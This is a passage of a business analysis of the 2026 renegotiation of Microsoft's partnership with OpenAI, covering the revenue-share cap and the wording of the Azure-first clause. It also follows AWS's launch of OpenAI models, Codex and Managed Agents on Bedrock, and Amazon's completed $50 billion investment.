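The announcement does not mention OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services, so that commitment presumably still stands. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", but the companies did not define "primary" or set a minimum share of OpenAI's spending that must go to Microsoft. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) describes that role as lasting through 2032, but the announcement gives that date only for the licence.

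### What each company gave up and received

According to Bloomberg, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of its Azure sales. Those payments were fairly small in 2024 but had probably grown since. In the earlier example, Microsoft would now make $63 of profit on a $100 sale of its own instead of $43, and OpenAI would receive nothing instead of $20.

This gives OpenAI a stronger reason to win customers away from Microsoft. It used to earn money when a customer bought its models from Azure, but now it earns money only if the customer buys directly from OpenAI or through a partner such as AWS. Stratechery predicted that the change would help Azure's managers accept the loss of exclusivity, because their profits would look much better without the payments to OpenAI.

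The cap probably involves far more money. The companies did not publish the amount. The best available figure is $38 billion, which The Information reported in May, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters said in a story carried by The Standard that it could not immediately verify the figure and that neither company had responded.

At 20%, OpenAI would reach $38 billion after $190 billion of sales. Rolfes expects that to happen around 2028. If so, Microsoft would receive nothing for the last two years or so of an arrangement that officially runs through 2030. It is unclear whether payments made before April count towards the total.

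Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* put OpenAI's estimated saving at $97 billion through 2030. Rolfes calculated that OpenAI would have paid between $108 billion and $135 billion under the old terms. Subtracting the $38 billion cap from the top of that range gives the same $97 billion, while subtracting it from the bottom gives $70 billion. Both savings figures assume that OpenAI meets its own very ambitious sales projections and that the panel would not have verified AGI before 2030. If OpenAI's sales fall short, its payments may never reach the cap, and Microsoft will have given up nothing by agreeing to it.

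Even so, Microsoft seems to have given up a lot of money. It owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, so it recovers part of that money as a shareholder. Microsoft also needed OpenAI to be able to pay for its Azure order, and Rolfes concluded that without the cap, OpenAI could not break even before its computing bills peaked.

Stratechery argued that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was the most important part of the deal, because Microsoft had been hurting its own investment by keeping OpenAI's models off AWS. The size of the stake makes this explanation plausible.

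Foley quoted two analysts at Directions on Microsoft who suggested other reasons. Wes Miller thought the new terms "should help distract regulators" who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in. David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while it worked with Anthropic. Both motives are plausible, but neither explains why Microsoft accepted a cap on money that OpenAI already owed it.

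### "Cannot and chooses not to"

OpenAI must ship its products first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". The wording is odd because a company that cannot do something has no choice to make. Both companies published it, so it is not an error on one company's website.

Foley paraphrased the condition as Microsoft being "unable or unwilling", and w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms* (2026) also replaced "and" with "or". On that reading, either reason alone would release OpenAI. If OpenAI built an agent that needed a type of chip Azure does not have, it could launch the agent on AWS immediately.

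If "and" has its usual meaning, OpenAI could go to AWS first only if Microsoft also decided not to get the chip. If Microsoft said it wanted to support the agent but needed six months to prepare, OpenAI might have to wait. The rule is coherent if "cannot" refers to what Azure can do today and "chooses not to" refers to Microsoft's decision about adding what is missing. It would work a little like the right of first refusal that Microsoft gave up in October, since Microsoft would get a chance to catch up before OpenAI went elsewhere.

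The literal reading gives an absurd result when Microsoft can support a product but refuses to. The exception would not apply, because Microsoft is able to support the product, so OpenAI would have to launch it first on Microsoft's cloud even though Microsoft would not support it there. The companies are unlikely to have given Microsoft a veto over new products in the same paragraph that let OpenAI sell on any cloud, so "or" is probably closer to what they meant, at least for that case. The full contract may well be clearer than the summary.

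The companies also did not define "first." Even an hour's lead would qualify, and it is unclear whether a limited preview on Azure would count as shipping.

### Was it a settlement?

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote in the announcement that they wanted to simplify their partnership and give both companies flexibility and certainty. They did not mention Amazon, the threatened lawsuit or any legal claims.

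The circumstances of the amendment connect it to the dispute much more strongly than its text does. Nadella and Altman had been meeting about the AWS deal, and the new terms removed the restriction they disagreed about. An interview with Altman and Garman that Stratechery recorded on Friday 24 April also shows how close the timing was. The two were promoting Bedrock Managed Agents, a service for running agents on AWS. The interviewer suggested that the product was more than OpenAI's models being available on AWS, adding, "I don't think that's allowed." Altman said the description was "pretty good".

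The interviewer then asked whether the product complied with all of OpenAI's agreements and would cause no trouble later. Altman replied that things would "evolve over time" but that he felt "very good about this as a way to start". Four days later, AWS launched both Managed Agents and the models themselves. OpenAI and Amazon seem to have prepared a product they thought the old contract allowed, then added ordinary access to the models once the new contract permitted it. If the models were already running on Bedrock for Managed Agents, opening them to developers would have depended more on permission than on engineering.

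Companies that settle a dispute usually sign a release, a promise not to sue over past conduct. Microsoft and OpenAI did not announce one, though the unpublished amendment may contain one. Microsoft may have had few claims to release. AWS had not opened the disputed products to customers before 27 April, so the breach Microsoft's camp had warned about had probably not happened. Engineers had presumably tested the models on Bedrock by then, but that would not have given customers access to an API.

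### What AWS started selling

AWS launched three products on 28 April, all in limited preview, so only selected customers could use them at first:

- **OpenAI's models.** Developers call them through Bedrock's own APIs, alongside models from Anthropic, Meta and others. OpenAI (2026) included GPT-5.5, its best model at the time.
- **Codex.** OpenAI's coding agent can send its requests to a model on Bedrock, and the programmer signs in with an AWS account.
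- **Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI.** AWS runs the agents, and OpenAI supplies the models and the harness.

In February, OpenAI and Amazon had not promised to offer GPT-5.5 or Codex on Bedrock, and Microsoft's old right covered both more clearly than it covered the SRE. A developer who sends a prompt to GPT-5.5 through Bedrock is using a model API on AWS. Codex normally sends the whole conversation history with each request, so on Bedrock it probably makes the kind of stateless call that the February joint statement reserved for Azure.

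The companies' language changed with the contract. In March, AWS staff were not supposed to say that the SRE "enables access to" OpenAI's models. In April, OpenAI headed part of its announcement "Making OpenAI models and APIs accessible to customers on AWS". Dresser told journalists and analysts at the launch that customers could now build "with access to models, to the API and Codex", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI’s AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026). The name of Managed Agents still included the cautious phrase "powered by", perhaps because Amazon had chosen it under the old rules.

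Making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive may have mattered as much as ending API exclusivity. AWS runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock's own inference engine, the software that runs a model and returns its answers. If Amazon needed a licence to do that, OpenAI could not have granted one while Microsoft's was exclusive.

AWS opened the models and Codex to all its customers on 1 June. It charges the same prices as OpenAI, according to its *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). The advantage of buying through AWS is mainly administrative. Many large companies have promised to spend a certain amount with AWS, and their use of OpenAI's models counts towards that amount. Customers can also apply the access controls and activity logs they already use for other AWS software.

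Amazon added the three GPT-5.6 models in July, two cybersecurity models for eligible customers in August, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Customers do not have to share data with OpenAI to use Astra on Bedrock.

### Is Managed Agents the SRE?

Altman used "Managed Agents" and "SRE" for the same thing. In the April interview, he spoke of the moment "when you go build a new kind of agent in the SRE". Managed Agents also matches the February announcement's description of the SRE. It remembers information between sessions, gives each agent its own identity, runs inside the customer's AWS environment and uses AgentCore.

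AWS also disclosed where the model calls go, which the companies did not say in February. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) describes agents that run "with all inference on Amazon Bedrock", so none of the calls go to Azure. AWS published this after the amendment, so it does not prove that the February design was the same, but it matches what Garman said before the new terms were public. Microsoft was therefore probably right about where the calls would run, though that alone would not have made them API access.

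The other promises from February had mixed results.

| Promised in February | What followed |
|---|---|
| The SRE on Bedrock within a few months | Managed Agents, in limited preview from 28 April |
| AWS as the only outside distributor of Frontier | No Frontier launch on Amazon's list of OpenAI releases, which runs to September |
| Custom models for Amazon's own applications | No launch on the same list |
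| Trainium chips for OpenAI's work | A mix of Trainium and other chips for Managed Agents, with more Trainium over time |
| $50 billion of investment | Amazon had paid all of it by the end of July |

Amazon's list does not include a general release of Managed Agents either. By September, AWS customers could freely use the models and Codex, which OpenAI and Amazon had not announced in February. As far as Amazon had announced, the product at the centre of the dispute was still in preview.

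### What stayed exclusive to AWS

Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI was offering the managed agent service "exclusively with Amazon". The interviewer asked whether that meant only that the product used Amazon's software, or also that OpenAI would not build anything similar with another cloud provider. Altman replied that "spiritually" the companies wanted a joint effort, which leaves the scope of the exclusivity unclear, and he gave no end date. Garman was also noncommittal when asked whether AWS might offer a similar service with another developer's models. He said that "the fullness of time is a long time" and that AWS was focused on OpenAI for now.

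Amazon's exclusivity seems to cover this combination of OpenAI's harness with AWS's security and computing. It cannot cover agents in general, because Microsoft encourages customers to build agents with OpenAI's models on its own Foundry Agent Service, and OpenAI sells its Agents API directly.

Managed Agents, which is exclusive to AWS, seems to conflict with the contract's rule that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure. AWS launched it the day after Microsoft and OpenAI announced that rule. The simplest explanation is that Managed Agents is Amazon's product, not OpenAI's. Amazon sells it under the Bedrock name, and Garman said that customers with a problem would call AWS, which would consult OpenAI if necessary. Microsoft might instead have declined to support the service because it depends on Amazon's AgentCore, or it could have agreed to the launch as part of the deal. The companies have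 not said which explanation is correct.

### What happened to Frontier

Frontier was the product in the *Financial Times* story, but it was not among the three products that AWS launched in April. In the interview, Altman said large companies were asking for somewhere to run agents, a layer for connecting them to data and controlling what they spend, and a workspace for employees. Frontier is meant to provide much of that layer. When the interviewer asked whether Frontier was part of the AWS product, Altman agreed that companies needed something of the kind but said the whole offering still needed work. This suggests that a version of Frontier for AWS was not ready in April, regardless of what the contract allowed.

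Amazon also planned to add some functions similar to Frontier's to its own services. It said AgentCore and Managed Agents would provide tools to enforce rules about what agents may do, find the agents a company already has, and evaluate their work. AWS customers might then need Frontier less.

The April amendment let OpenAI serve Frontier from any cloud, but it could not cancel OpenAI's commitments to Amazon. Unless OpenAI and Amazon have changed their own agreement, AWS is still the only third-party cloud provider that may distribute Frontier.

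### How "Azure first" has worked

The launches of two model families since April show how much Microsoft's head start matters in practice. Microsoft (2026) announced GPT-5.6 on Azure on 9 July, and Amazon announced the same models on Bedrock that day, so any lead Azure had was only hours. Perhaps the companies treat a simultaneous launch as good enough.

Azure had a longer lead with GPT-6 Astra: five days, if limited access counts. Microsoft began offering the model to customers in a limited-access programme on 3 September, and AWS announced its general availability on Amazon Bedrock on 8 September (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

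The comparison is less certain for general availability, when any customer can use a model. Microsoft announced this by revising its original post. The revised version, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was last edited on 14 September but does not give the date of the wider release. StorageReview's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra Hits GA in Microsoft Foundry* was apparently online by 5 September, which would put Azure about three days ahead of Bedrock.

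In its own announcement of Astra, OpenAI told customers in a single sentence that the model would reach its API, Azure and Bedrock in the coming days. It did not present Azure's priority as a selling point.

A lead of a few days has little commercial value. A bank that keeps its records on AWS will not move them to Azure to get a model five days sooner. Under the old terms, the bank could not have bought the model from AWS at all. The rule could become more valuable if OpenAI released a product that took months to adapt to a second cloud.

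### Amazon pays in full

Amazon reported on 31 July that it had completed its $50 billion investment. After the initial $15 billion, it paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026). Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites the *Financial Times* as putting Amazon's stake in OpenAI at roughly 5%.

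Amazon did not state in its filing what had released the money. OpenAI had not gone public. The contract published in February required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares once OpenAI met the secret milestone. The second-quarter payment covered only some of them, so it looks more like a voluntary purchase, which the contract also allowed. OpenAI may then have reached the milestone in July, or Amazon may have chosen to buy the rest. The passages Amazon blacked out could also contain a schedule that explains both payments.

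Once Amazon had paid, OpenAI no longer risked losing the investment if the joint collaboration agreement ended, so a successful challenge to that agreement would have threatened only the services.

### Relations since the summer

Microsoft became a larger customer of AWS that summer, evidently because Azure was still short of computers. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*, reported in June that growing demand for AI had exceeded what Azure could provide for GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code.

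Microsoft was also reportedly trying to rely less on outside developers. In July, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) described a move towards its own models to cut costs. A month later, however, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings that still put OpenAI's share of its AI revenue at about 70%.

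No new dispute among the three companies over hosting, launch order or Amazon's exclusive on Managed Agents had come to light by early December 2026.
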